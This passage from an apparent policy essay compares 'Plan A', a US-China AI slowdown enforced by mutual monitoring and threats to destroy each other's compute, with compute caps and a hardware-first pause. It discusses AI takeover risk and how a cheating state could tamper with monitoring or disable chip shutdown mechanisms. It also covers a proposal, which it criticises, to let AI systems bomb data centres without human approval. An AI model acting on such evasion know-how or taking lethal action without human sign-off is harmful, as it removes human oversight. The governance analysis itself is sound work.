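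The 95 percent figure also depends on the plan working as written. The same article cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Suppose that risk applied equally to Plan A and to compute caps, and that a breakdown returned the chance of a great future to 20 percent. The overall chance of a great future would then be about 58 percent under Plan A and 35 percent under compute caps. Even if accumulated compute made every breakdown of Plan A a disaster, the chance under Plan A would still be about 48 percent.

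Plan A survives the objection on the author's numbers, but largely because of the 45-point gap between a good version of one policy and a crude version of the other. It would also lose its advantage if the extra chips made a breakdown much more likely, which is half of Forethought's argument.

### Whether either government would carry out the threat

For the threat to work, a government has to notice a breach quickly, destroy the other side's compute just as quickly, and be willing to do it. Forethought doubts all of this, and warns that a delay of days in noticing the breach or destroying the compute could be too long. The country that broke the deal could tamper with the monitoring equipment, use millions of AI workers to look for weaknesses in it, and copy its best models elsewhere before it lost the data centres. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips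 or sent troops to protect them.

Adding more countries makes the threat harder to arrange. If Europe became a third AI power, some of its data centres would be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China and Europe might cheat together.

Forethought worries most about whether governments would be willing to enforce Plan A. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. The same fear would discourage a government from enforcing Plan A, because if China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since they could soon replace the data centres. By the late 2030s these would make up most of the economy. Governments waited years before restoring UN sanctions on Iran, even though the sanctions did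 far less damage to their own economies.

The reserves make this problem worse for China. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by returning to a tenth of American compute. Reserves closer to equal would make China's threat more credible, but they would weaken the American fallback that makes the plan attractive to Washington. It is hard to see a ratio that would provide both a credible Chinese threat and a strong American fallback.

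Forethought suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and few governments would accept that risk from AI systems they had signed a treaty to control.

False or doubtful alarms would be common. In a comment under the review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the reviewer points out that radar can show whether somebody has launched a missile, while evidence of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who often disagree. He also thinks a government might use the threat for unrelated reasons. China could destroy everyone's compute if it believed its economy depended on chips less than America's did. The reserves create a similar temptation for the United States, whose share of the two countries' compute would rise from 64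 to 91 percent after a collapse.

### The missing decision procedure

The review's main criticism is that Plan A contains "only half of a deal". The plan describes in detail how each country would watch the other and could destroy the other's compute, but it has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that.

One episode in the story shows the gap. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators consider such models acceptable, but American regulators want to ban them because they can't fully test a model before release if it gains new abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

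This could happen, but it is not a rule either government could rely on when signing. The reviewer compares it unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce results that raw power alone would not. He suspects that Plan A leaves the procedure out because none would satisfy both sides. If only two countries vote, they can deadlock, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. The council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has the same problem.

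One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He argued that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the current situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The reviewer answered that the lack of structure would deter a government from signing, because signing would replace a vague risk from AI with a definite risk that a rival could cripple its economy.

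The reviewer is right about signing, because a government will want to know what happens after an ordinary disagreement before it puts its most valuable industry within a rival's reach. Governments can settle this more easily in a convergence schedule, for example by agreeing to go ahead with half of the planned increase, whereas there is no obvious halfway point between allowing continual learning and banning it. The schedule avoids such questions because it doesn't cover software, so a government worried about the Chinese company's discovery would still have to raise it with Beijing directly.

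### Who gains if the deal fails

If Plan A failed, China would be in a much better position than when it started. It would have over half as much compute as the United States instead of a tenth, as well as the published algorithms. If both countries destroyed their data centres, China would lose the compute but keep the algorithms and probably the most advanced chip technology. Forethought fears that China might then win a race and that one dictator could rule the world. It still calls the objection "far from decisive", because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of a global dictatorship.

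Friedman makes the political version of the argument in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but they are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A convergence schedule faces the same conflict over chips, but it does not require American companies to publish their methods.

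Plan A's supporters expect China to sign because it is losing the race and would benefit from a tie. The review questions whether Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. It estimates that Chinese models are only about eight months behind and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, among other things. The author who replied agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but said it would give the United States more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but both governments must want a deal at the same time.

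### Pausing hardware first

Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A, banning the construction of new compute and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through software. A breakdown would then be less sudden because fewer chips would be waiting to be used. The drawbacks, which Plan A identifies, are that software leaks to secret projects and that developers would have to work with less readable models sooner. Forethought would reduce the leaks with better security and with algorithms that run well only on very large or specialised clusters.

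Its strongest argument is that nobody can yet say which of the two policies is safer, so it makes sense to begin with the one that is easier to reverse. If the governments pause hardware first and later find that software is too hard to make safe, they can build more chips. If they build first and later find that they cannot verify the agreement, they have to destroy extremely valuable factories and data centres.

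The Plan A team takes the idea seriously. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests developing a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which would address the dry tinder and be easier to enforce. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also lists "GPU Arms Control", limits on each country's stock or supply of AI chips modelled on past arms reductions. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant guesses that heavy limits on compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. One Plan A author ranks this approach among about five that can compete with Plan A.

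A plain hardware ban would leave China with a tenth of American compute. Forethought might accept this, since it wants variants that keep more of the current balance, but Beijing probably wouldn't. A convergence schedule is a hardware pause with an exception for China. On the shrinking path, the exception raises the two countries' combined compute by only 9 percent. It does give up some of the flexibility Forethought values, because once China has built its chips, persuading it to remove them would be as hard as persuading the United States to remove its own.
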